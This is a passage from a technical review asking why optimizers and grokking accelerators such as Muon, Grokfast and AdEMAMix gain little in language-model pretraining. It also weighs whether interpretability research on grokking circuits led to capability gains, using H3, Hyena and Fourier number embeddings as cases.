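Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as efficiently as possible. In February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, by Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, reported using Muon to train Moonlight, a language model from the developers of Kimi. Tveit and colleagues tested Muon on grokking that April, citing both the NanoGPT results and the February paper. The grokking results therefore played no part in Muon's design or its first use on larger models.

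Moonlight uses Muon with a different scale factor. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, give it as:

$$0.2\sqrt{\max(n_{\text{in}}, n_{\text{out}})}$$

The typical change to a weight depends on the shape and size of its matrix with the original scaling factor, but is always about 0.2 times the learning rate with Moonlight's. Scaling alone did not help in Wang's tests on modular addition, but in a large model the factor determines how fast each matrix learns relative to the others.

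Weight decay also mattered. When Semenov and colleagues trained 124-million-weight models with small batches, the original Muon did worse than AdamW. A version with weight decay on all the weights did much better at every model size they tried. As in the grokking experiments, leaving out weight decay can reverse a comparison between optimizers, though here the omission hurt the new method.

### How much Muon saves with tuned baselines

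In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla optimum, a rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens per weight. They tuned each optimizer's settings separately, because the best settings for one can be poor for another.

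The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all multiplied the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight separately. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues also found that two optimizers can swap rank late in a run, when the learning rate falls. Comparing them before the run ends can therefore pick the wrong one, as can using first crossing on a grokking task.

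The 2026 sequel tried to stop the gain from shrinking. Wen and colleagues replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which holds the size of each weight matrix constant:

$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot N\big(W_t - \eta R\cdot N(u_t)\big)$$

Here u is the update from Muon or another optimizer, N divides a matrix by its overall size, and R is the matrix's size at the start of training. Every step has the same length relative to the weights, so the learning rate alone sets how far the weights turn. The motivation came from theory about weight decay in networks with normalization layers, where decay mainly controls how fast the weights turn.

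At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon again gained about 10%, meaning AdamW would need about 110 billion tokens to match Muon trained on 100 billion. With Hyperball, the gain was 20 to 30% and increased with longer training. In runs with 8 billion weights and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both of these runs by hand, so this result is less certain than the results at 1.2 billion weights.

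For comparison, the sequel also includes results from a public contest based on NanoGPT, with a fixed model and dataset. In a single run, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279. A tuned Muon took 3,325, which is 1.7 times as fast. AdamW with Hyperball reached a lower loss, 3.274, in 4,875 steps, so part of the gap between AdamW and Muon comes from how the AdamW baseline handles weight size. The contest model is also small.

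The 1.1-fold gain for Muon and the 1.95-fold gain for AdEMAMix come from different models, data and tuning, so they do not show that AdEMAMix is the better optimizer. The comparison by Semenov and colleagues at 720 million weights is better evidence, and it favors AdEMAMix.

### Fewer tokens, but more time

Training on fewer tokens saves time only if each step takes about as long as before. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured both token and time savings on a single graphics card. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task and then trained with five new seeds. The table gives the results for their two language models, based on the average validation loss over the whole run.

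| | 17.7 million weights | 33.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muon's advantage with equal data | 3.25% | 4.46% |
| AdamW's advantage with equal time | 6.96% | 3.38% |
| Muon's training speed relative to AdamW's | 38% | 47% |
| Share of time in the optimizer, Muon | 63% | 56% |
| Share of time in the optimizer, AdamW | 9% | 9% |

Models learned more from each token with Muon, but Muon processed fewer than half as many tokens per second as AdamW, so AdamW was ahead at any given time for most of the run. By the end, the gap between the two larger models had narrowed to 0.73%, which could be due to chance. On two image tasks, Muon's advantage per example was large enough that it was also faster than AdamW in elapsed time.

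The models and batches were both very small. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration on an n × n matrix take about 30n³ arithmetic operations, regardless of batch size, while computing the gradient for B tokens takes about 6n²B. The ratio is 5n/B, or 47% for the larger model here, which is 384 wide and trained on 4,096 tokens per step. For a model 2,048 wide with a million tokens per step, it is about 1%. The measured slowdown was well above 47%, so the arithmetic explains only part of it. Akhtar and colleagues did not determine how much came from inefficient use of the graphics card.

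They do not extend their ranking to larger models, and they cite work on a model with 8 billion weights where Muon slowed training much less. In their own larger language model, using three rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five cut training time by 22% and made the average validation loss only 0.74% worse, though this was a single run. Wang's one-round version on modular addition was also faster per step, but its accuracy later collapsed on most seeds.

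Muon was also harder to tune than AdamW. For Muon, trying one of the 23 settings at random gave a loss that was on average 13.7% worse than the best setting's, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten random tries, both figures fell below 1%.

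## Why did the toy-task gains not carry over to language models?

The gains failed to carry over partly because many of them shrink against tuned baselines, and few of the accelerators have had a controlled test in pretraining. But even an accelerator that works well on modular addition may help little in pretraining. Pretraining may have hardly any delay between fitting the data and generalizing, involve too many skills for one gradient filter, depend mainly on compute and gradient noise, or lack the conditions that make small networks grok. Several of these could be true at once.

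### Little delay to remove

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on about 3,830 pairs, and it went through them roughly 14,000 times before the cleanup phase ended. A language model sees most of its text about once, so a method for speeding up generalization has little delay to shorten.

Suppose, hypothetically, that delayed generalization takes up 2% of a pretraining run and a new method makes that part 50 times as fast. The run then takes 0.98 + 0.02/50, or 98.04%, of its original time, so the method saves about 2%. Removing the delay completely would save barely more. In general, if delay takes up a share f of training and a method makes that share s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

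$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

| Share of training that is delay | Overall gain from a 50-fold speed-up of that share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02-fold |
| 10% | 1.11-fold |
| 50% | 1.96-fold |
| 99% | 34-fold |

The baseline run of Lee and colleagues belongs in the last row because it took about 97 times as many steps to generalize as to fit its training set. Shorter delays could account for all of Muon's 1.1-fold gain in pretraining only if delays took up at least 9% of the run.

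The toy experiments support this explanation, since the delay on modular arithmetic disappears when there is enough data. Song and Ye's estimate of storage capacity also supports it. A language model with a loss of 3 nats is missing about 4.3 bits of information per token. If it trains on 20 tokens per weight, it would have to store about 87 bits per weight to memorize its corpus, but Song and Ye's small transformers could store only 0.785. That figure comes from tiny arithmetic networks, but even if a language model could store ten times as much per weight, its corpus would still be far too large to memorize.

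A smooth loss curve does not rule out delayed generalization, because the loss averages over a huge number of abilities. If each ability had its own delay at a different time, the average could still fall smoothly, and shortening all the delays could speed up the whole run. Researchers therefore have to look for delays in individual abilities, and two studies have done so.

### Delays in a model with 7 billion weights

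Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights trained in roughly one pass over its corpus. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each of four domains (math, code, common sense and a scientific specialty), the researchers took 10,000 samples from the training corpus and 10,000 benchmark questions.

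Grokking had to be redefined for language model training. A training sample counts as memorized once its loss is low and stays close to its final value. Generalization is measured by benchmark scores, after each checkpoint is briefly fine-tuned to follow instructions. Grokking then means that benchmark scores start to climb well after the loss on related training samples has leveled off.

By this definition they found delays, at different times for different parts of the data. They grouped the training samples by when the model memorized them and the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, then matched the two sets of groups by text similarity. In the four math pairs they plotted, accuracy jumped after the training loss had settled. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. Math and code scores rose only after the model had memorized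 many more samples than it needed for the other two domains.

"Memorized" has a different meaning here than in modular addition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on that sample, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. They measured the delay between predicting a kind of text well and answering exam questions about it. Answering the questions is harder, so a delay is unsurprising and doesn't imply that the model had stored its training text and later replaced it with a rule.

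Some of the pattern also comes from how the questions were sorted. Each group contains questions whose answers became reliable at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump near that checkpoint. The timing of the jump relative to the training loss is more informative, but that comparison depends on whether matching by text similarity found the training data that mattered.

Li and colleagues also found that after the loss on a group of samples had settled, the samples' routes through the experts became more alike, and each route became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy much more consistently than training or validation loss did, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 in every domain. However, each correlation was calculated from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any two quantities that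 drift in one direction will correlate strongly over such a short series.

### Delays in learning grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study for lacking a validation split and for including a fine-tuning step, which makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining. Their study stays closer to the original definition of grokking. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps, without fine-tuning.

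The test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The contrast in each pair falls within a short phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The lag is the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed pairs.

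The table gives the results for the 60-million-weight model, which they trained three times.

| Grammatical pattern | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
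| "There is" before words such as "soon" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers could measure a transition in only these six of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs. In 19 others, the model already did well within the first 300 steps, and in 27 it never reached 80% accuracy. The selection did not favor sets where exposed pairs came first, so five out of six is a fair count, but it applies only to patterns that small models learn at a time when the transition can be measured.

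To check that the lags were not due to chance, Muckatira and colleagues compared each one with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. This rules out split size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that occur in web text tend to consist of common words, and a model probably learns those sooner whether or not it has trained on the exact phrase. Matching exposed and unexposed pairs on word frequency would be a better control. Another problem is that a pair counts as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned the pattern.

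The lags are delays of a sort, but they are short. A step covers about 131,000 tokens, so lags of 100 to 900 steps correspond to 13 to 118 million tokens. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, a 60-million-weight model would train on 1.2 billion tokens, and each lag would be 1% to 10% of that. The rest of the model keeps learning during a lag, so removing the lag would save less training than its length suggests.

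Neither study tested acceleration. Li and colleagues analyzed saved checkpoints from a finished run, and Muckatira and colleagues used one training recipe for each model size. A direct test would train the same small model with and without an accelerator, tune both versions, and record both the lags and the overall held-out loss. If the lags shrank severalfold but the loss curve hardly moved, there was little overall delay to remove. If the whole loss curve also shifted earlier, delays within single abilities would matter more than they appear to in the smooth average.

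### Many skills at once

Once a small network has fitted its training set on modular addition, it has little left to learn except one general procedure. A filter that amplifies every steady gradient will then mostly amplify the one that leads to that procedure. Nanda and colleagues warned that their task needs only one circuit, while larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

A steady gradient in pretraining can come from many sources, such as a general skill, common word pairs, or a license text that recurs throughout the corpus. Grokfast at its usual strength triples all of these gradients, so the general skill grows three times as fast, but so do the steady patterns it competes with. The filter's memory is also set by a single number, which Lee and colleagues tuned to the delay of one task. One setting is unlikely to suit a language model, which learns different things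 at different times. In OLMoE, the groups of data that Li and colleagues followed settled at steps ranging from 125,000 to 615,000. In the grammar study, the overall training loss fell smoothly while the patterns emerged at different times, and the largest changes occurred in different attention heads for each pattern.

Slow gradients can still be useful when a model learns many skills at once. AdEMAMix adds a very slow moving average of gradients to Adam and does well on ordinary web text. Small networks can also grok addition and multiplication together, although a text corpus is far more varied than two related tasks. The mix of skills seems to explain why slow gradients are not specifically the ones that lead to generalization, but it explains less well why amplifying them would not help at all.

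One could test directly whether the slow part of the gradient favors generalization in a language model. At a checkpoint, one would split the gradient into its slow average and the remainder, take a small step of equal length along each from the same weights, and measure the loss on repeated training passages, on new text and on tests of individual skills. If the slow part mostly helps with new text, that would suggest it does favor generalization. If it helps just as much with passages the model has seen many times, that would suggest it is only the part of the gradient that stays steady across training steps.

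### Compute and gradient noise

Each pretraining step uses a small sample of the corpus, so its gradient is partly noise. A larger batch reduces the noise but takes more compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) summarizes earlier work on the critical batch size, below which developers can increase the batch size and learning rate together and finish in fewer steps without wasting tokens. Above that size, each extra token contributes less. Progress in pretraining depends largely on how many tokens the hardware can process and how well the optimizer uses noisy gradients.

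The grokking delay is a different problem from sampling noise. Nanda and colleagues computed each gradient from the entire training set, which eliminates sampling noise, and their networks still took thousands of steps to generalize. A method that shortens the delay therefore may not help with noise.

Gradient filtering's advantage against noise largely disappears over a long run. For example, if a weight has a steady gradient of 1 and random noise of about 10, then over 10,000 steps the steady part adds up to 10,000, and the noise, which partly cancels, adds up to about 1,000. The filter adds twice the running average of the gradients at each step, and over thousands of steps those averages contain the same noise as the gradients themselves. Both totals therefore roughly triple, and their ratio stays the same. A higher learning rate would have much the same effect. The filter makes individual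 steps less jumpy than a higher learning rate would, which could make training more stable, but a baseline with a well-tuned learning rate should recover much of any gain.

The pretraining results fit this explanation fairly well. Much of AdEMAMix's advantage comes from a well-timed slowdown, which is a standard way to reduce the effect of noise late in a run. Muon fits less well, because nobody has shown that its gain comes from handling noise better.

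Varying the batch size can test why an accelerator helps. If it helps by reducing the effects of gradient noise, its advantage over a tuned AdamW should shrink as the batch grows well past the critical size. An advantage from removing the delay in generalization should remain, because that delay occurs even without noise.

### Scarce data, large weights and weak regularization

Experimenters usually have to create the conditions for grokking, with small training sets or oversized starting weights. Language model pretraining uses normal starting weights and far more data. Its regularization is also weak, with a usual weight decay of 0.1, compared with 1 in the best-known grokking runs. Weak regularization seems to do no harm when the text is new to the model, because the model has memorized little that weight decay would need to remove. Scarce data is therefore probably the condition that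 matters most, and the obvious test is to see whether a language model groks when trained on scarce text.

Developers have reason to run that test because they could run out of new text to train on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a possible way past this "data wall", since a model trained for much longer on the old text might eventually find a general solution.

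So far, language models trained on repeated text have overfitted instead of grokking. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, held-out loss fell at first as they repeated the data, then rose, and a model with 1.4 billion weights ended up with a higher loss than one with 600 million. They then tuned the settings for each model size.

| Weights | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Weight decay |
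|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. At the peak learning rate, weight decay shrinks each of the largest model's weights by 0.32% per step, about three times as much as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Strong weight decay is the only resemblance to grokking, since the best number of passes over the data is 8 or 16 rather than several thousand.

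Other groups found similar results. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. Retuning it with strong weight decay lowered the held-out loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They gained a little more by training on a second copy of each passage with random words hidden, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* reports that more passes over the data and larger models do not steadily improve performance by themselves, but regularization and averaging several models can help.

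Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage from repetition into a formula. For a model with N weights, U unique tokens and R extra passes after the first, the simplest version is:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{b}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the unpredictability of text, the loss added by a model that is too small, and the loss added by too little training. The last term is overfitting, and raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut its coefficient P by about 70%. A more detailed version of the formula, in which each extra pass does more damage than the one before, fits better. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the formula gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 passes as the best choice. That model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss)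 of 17.73, compared with 20.44 for the 700 million weights and 10 passes given by the older Chinchilla formula. In this experiment, extra compute helped more when used for a larger model than for more passes over the same data.

These experiments do not rule out late generalization. Lovelace and colleagues stopped at 16 passes, and in Power and colleagues' division run, held-out loss rose for a very long time before it fell. Stopping when the loss starts to rise would miss any later recovery.

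There is reason to doubt a full recovery, though, because text is partly unpredictable. In modular addition, every question has one right answer, so a general rule can reproduce the training answers perfectly and make the memorized ones redundant. A language model that has learned everything general about its corpus can still lower its training loss by memorizing which word happened to come next. Weight decay can penalize this memorization enough to outweigh its benefit, but no general circuit can reach the same training loss.

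Researchers could settle whether language models can grok under toy-like conditions by taking a small model that has already overfitted a tiny corpus, raising its weight decay, and training it for thousands more passes. If held-out loss fell below its earlier best, the answer would be yes, and they could then test whether gradient filtering or Muon makes the loss fall sooner. If the loss only returned to about its earlier best, the extra training would have gained nothing over stopping early.

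### Where faster training would help with repeated data

Repeated data may still be the most promising setting for an accelerator, for a reason that has little to do with grokking. Min trained models on a pool of one billion tokens and found that small batches worked best. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best held-out loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Formulas from single-pass training give batch sizes about three to five times the best size. With large batches, training loss kept falling while held-out loss rose, so Min suggests that the noise in small batches acts as regularization. At 16 sequences, the extra steps led to overfitting again.

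Min reassembled the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same matrix for input and output embeddings, and applied weight decay to that matrix. These changes raised the best number of passes from 20 to 32 for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for the smallest, which had 153 million weights. Grokking experiments also use many passes, but the smallest model was still slowly learning a corpus too large for it to memorize. Song and Ye's capacity estimate implies that it could store only about a fortieth of the information it would need.

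Training with small batches takes very long because it needs many steps, and each has to wait for the previous one. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 20 years to train on 10 trillion unique tokens. An optimizer that needed fewer steps would be valuable even if each step took more compute. It would also have to preserve the regularizing effect of noise, which averaging gradients over many steps might weaken. Min tried several ways to combine large batches with the benefits of small-batch noise, but none gave clear, consistent improvements. Kim, Xu and Min all trained with AdamW, so a natural next step would be to compare it with a tuned Muon or AdEMAMix under the same limits.

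### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to toy conditions than pretraining is, because it continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialized dataset, often for several passes. A set of 10,000 answers with 100 tokens each holds perhaps 4 million bits, less than a thousandth of what a model with 7 billion weights could store by Song and Ye's estimate. Such a model can memorize the answers very quickly, and in modular arithmetic, networks that memorize faster than they generalize are the ones that grok.

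Unlike a newly initialized network, a pretrained model already has a large stock of useful features. If the new task only recombines them, the model may generalize at once. Delayed generalization seems more likely when the task depends on an unfamiliar rule, such as arithmetic over invented symbols. An experimenter could fine-tune a model on such a task, vary the number of examples, and compare gradient filtering with AdamW at its best weight decay. This would take little compute and would show whether the toy results depend on small networks or only on small datasets.

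Even a positive result might save little money, because fine-tuning runs are short compared with pretraining. Learning more from scarce examples could be more useful than saving training steps. For example, Kim and colleagues found that in continued pretraining on math text, an average of several models, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, did better than ordinary training on all 73 billion.

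### Sudden jumps in reinforcement learning

Language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards do show long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement. In this method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes such jumps in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a Nemotron model with 14 billion, on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. In one run, performance collapsed after further training.

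The paper calls this "RL grokking", but the jump is in the share of training problems that the model solves completely. During the plateau the model has not fitted its training set at all, so there is no delay between fitting and generalizing.

The cause is also different. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), reward stays close to zero until the model can reliably produce correct solutions of the required length. Until then, the gradient comes mostly from lucky guesses, which teach the model nothing useful. A common version of the method compares the model's answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer is wrong. If the model gives eight answers per problem and each has a 0.1% chance of being correct, it gets at least one right on only 0.8% of problems. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is 57%.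 Learning therefore accelerates sharply once it has begun.

Gradient filtering is poorly suited to the plateau because there is hardly any steady gradient to amplify. It might help the model hold on to its first rare successes, but making them more frequent seems more direct. The theory predicts long plateaus when one level of difficulty is much harder than the last, which suggests adding problems of intermediate difficulty. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) instead tries to predict which hard problems a model will soon start solving, so that training can use them.

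## Did the circuit analyses themselves lead to more capable systems?

There is little evidence that the circuit analyses led to more capable systems. None of the accelerators described so far depends on the Fourier multiplication circuit, and only one includes any part of it. The best candidate for a real gain is a method that gives numbers to a language model as points on circles, which greatly reduces the data small models need to learn arithmetic. Such a gain would be a capability spillover, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for understanding or safety.

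### The worry about publishing

Within weeks of the first circuit analysis, Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that many kinds of interpretability research do more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. He thought there was some chance that Nanda's analysis of grokking would improve capabilities in the long run, but he still considered it right to publish the analysis.

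A commenter, evidently Nanda because Hobbhahn's reply mentions "your grokking work", asked whether Hobbhahn had a particular concern in mind. Nanda said this was the interpretability work that worried him least, because it was specific to toy models and far from the research frontier. He was judging his own research, but others could check that reason. Hobbhahn replied that the analysis could help people understand fast generalization, and that others could use that understanding to make networks learn faster. Nanda expected any effect on capabilities to be indirect and very hard to model.

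The debate grew in 2023, after the designers of H3, a new language-model architecture, credited interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3. In a comment there, Lawrence Chan, a coauthor of the 2023 circuit analysis, recalls that concern about H3 was one reason he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote about whether to publish such research. The comment is unsigned in some copies of the page, but another commenter names Lawrence and Marius as the two writers.

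Interpretability research could produce a better design directly or give someone else the idea for one. Better tools could also help engineers find out faster why a model performs badly. If the research has rarely improved models so far, that may only be because the tools are weak. If making a model safe requires understanding it deeply, that understanding would probably also help people improve it.

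*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) argued for keeping some results closed on these grounds. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected the field to come across such insights before it succeeded enough to matter for safety. He proposed that researchers share them freely within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy slows research and that openly published capabilities research was a much bigger problem.

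One comment on his post gives a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Most progress has come from trying changes to an architecture and keeping those that work. This gets harder as models become more expensive to train, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas. Small models remain cheap to experiment on, though, and Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 of them to compare optimizers.

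Under a stricter view from the same year, research is dangerous if it clarifies how a model computes without providing a reliable way to change that computation. The grokking analysis would count as dangerous, since it explains a finished network without offering a way to control a larger one. But an explanation only helps people build stronger models if it applies to those models, and the key frequencies of a network that adds modulo 113 do not apply to them.

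The opposing view appears in the comments on *Request*, another 2023 post by Soares, who used it to ask people to stop advancing AI capabilities. One commenter wrote that good interpretability tools would also be good debugging tools, and so would speed up progress. Another asked for one substantial advance in which interpretability research had been decisive, and claimed that its record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone replied with the example of Hyena, the successor to H3, provided that it delivered what its paper promised.

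### Where the accelerators came from

Hobbhahn correctly guessed that people would try to make networks generalize faster. The methods they developed had other origins.

| Method | Source of the idea | Role of the circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient filtering | Treating each weight's gradients as a signal over time | None |
| StableMax and ⊥Grad | Rounding errors and growing logits | A brief check of a finished network |
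| Egalitarian gradient descent | The singular values of gradients | None |
| Muon | Fast training of small language models | None |
| AdEMAMix | Making use of very old gradients in language models | None |
| Embedding transfer | Reusing features that a weaker model has learned | Not required |
| Sphere+Fourier | Fixing the length of hidden vectors | Its starting embedding resembles the circuit's |

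Muon and AdEMAMix would clearly exist without the circuit analyses, because their designers were working on language models. Gradient filtering and egalitarian gradient descent needed only the delayed generalization that Power and colleagues had reported. It is less clear whether embedding transfer would exist without the analyses. Knowing that a network stores its numbers as circles in the embedding makes the embedding an obvious part to transfer. But Power and colleagues had already plotted a loop of numbers in their network's output weights before anyone had worked out the algorithm it used.

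Sphere+Fourier is the only one of these methods that builds in something like the circuit, by starting the embedding with sine and cosine waves. This initialization does not seem necessary, because a network that started with a random embedding but had projection, normalized output weights and weight decay learned addition about as fast as the full design. The two networks also differ in other settings, so the waves may still help, but most of the speed-up evidently comes from something else.

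An experimenter could use the circuit much more directly by finding the key frequencies in one run and amplifying the parts of the gradient that strengthen them in the next. This might well shorten the delay before generalization, but it would work only for modular addition. To help a language model, a method has to work even when nobody knows which circuits the model will need, so it cannot use the most detailed findings of the analysis.

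The analyses made modular addition a more useful test task, for instance in Harwani's experiments on flatness, and Prieto and colleagues learned from them what to look for in a trained network. Both uses helped researchers interpret an experiment, but neither gave them an idea for a new training method.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

H3 is a stronger example of interpretability leading to a better model, but the research behind it was not about grokking. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much attention computation. State space models avoid this by passing a running summary along the text. They had performed worse than transformers on language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

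They used two small tests. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then the letter a, and must answer 2. In the other, it must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had traced this kind of recall in transformers to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. They argued that this ability accounts for most of what transformers learn from their context.

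Existing state space models did badly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to do both. One component stores recent tokens, another keeps information for the rest of the sequence, and the layer makes comparisons by multiplying their outputs by signals from the input.

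The table gives accuracy on the two tests for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text (lower is better) for models with about 125 million weights.

| Model | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
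| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

This is much better evidence of influence than a citation. The tests exposed a weakness, the new layer corrected it, and perplexity on ordinary text improved from 24.0 to 21.0. The new layer contributed less to the result that got more attention, a hybrid that beat the transformer by 1.0 points, since Gated State Spaces with the same two attention layers already beat the transformer by 0.8.

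It is also hard to say what would have happened without the interpretability work. Fu and colleagues describe their layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and already used multiplication in a similar way. They cite a separate source for the associative recall test. They might have found the same weakness with that test alone, although the research on induction heads gave them a reason to think the weakness mattered for language.

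### What an acknowledgment can show

According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the Hyena paper says that the work "would not have been possible without" earlier research, including Nanda and colleagues' circuit analysis of grokking. If that is literally true, the analysis helped produce a more efficient language model.

Hyena's design gives little support for the idea that it drew on the grokking circuit analyses. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalized H3 by alternating a long convolution, which mixes information from all earlier positions, with multiplication by signals computed from the input. They also extended H3's small tests and used them to compare designs. They name recall and induction as the basic tests, both of which have clear links to the work on attention. The paper uses Fourier transforms only to compute the convolutions quickly,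 a standard technique. The waves in these transforms run over positions in a text, while those in the modular-addition circuit run over the numbers being added.

The citations are also imprecise. Poli and colleagues list the original grokking paper by Power and colleagues as an example of mechanistic interpretability, although that paper reported delayed generalization without reverse-engineering a circuit. An author may cite a paper because it supplied a method, a test task or general encouragement, or because readers expect to see it. Showing that the circuit analysis changed Hyena would require identifying a design choice that would have been different without it. The designers may have made such a choice, but neither the layer's formula nor the listed tests reveal one.

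Hyena's measured gains were limited. At 335 million weights, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation, and it was about twice as fast as a highly optimized version of attention on sequences of 8,000 tokens.

Chan commented on the case study that, to his knowledge, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. Later developments make this less clear for H3. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) builds on the H3 block, and Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine attention with layers from the Mamba family. H3 therefore influenced models in practical use, and the tests based on induction heads had some part in that. There is no comparable connection between these models and modular addition.

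### Fourier number embeddings

The most direct use of Fourier features is in arithmetic. Language models usually split a long number into several tokens and have to learn how the pieces fit together. Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, instead give each number a single embedding made of points on circles. For a number x and a circle with period T, the two coordinates are:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right) \qquad T = 10,\ 100,\ 1000,\ \dots$$

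For example, 847 is 0.7 of the way around the circle with period 10, in the same place as 7 and 17. It is at 0.47 of a turn on the circle with period 100, and at 0.847 on the circle with period 1,000. Each extra digit therefore needs only one more circle, which adds two coordinates. Adding 38 to 847 moves the point on the period-10 circle forward by 0.8 of a turn, from 0.7 to 1.5. This is the same position as 0.5, which corresponds to 5, the last digit of 885.

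Models with this embedding reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with one sixty-fourth of the data that models with ordinary number tokens needed. Of all the cases discussed here, this gain most plausibly came from a circuit analysis. Zhou and colleagues say they were inspired by the discovery that pretrained language models already represent numbers with Fourier-like features.

That discovery came from interpretability work on a different network. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), several of the same researchers found that a language model adds ordinary numbers by using slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is even. Models trained from scratch on addition made poor use of the fast waves, but giving such a model pretrained number embeddings restored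 its accuracy. This second result is an obvious reason to build the waves in from the beginning.

The modular-addition circuit is therefore at most an indirect source. It showed that a transformer can add by rotating, which made it natural to look for periodic features in larger models. Researchers might have found these features anyway, because it is common to try a Fourier transform on the embeddings of consecutive numbers.

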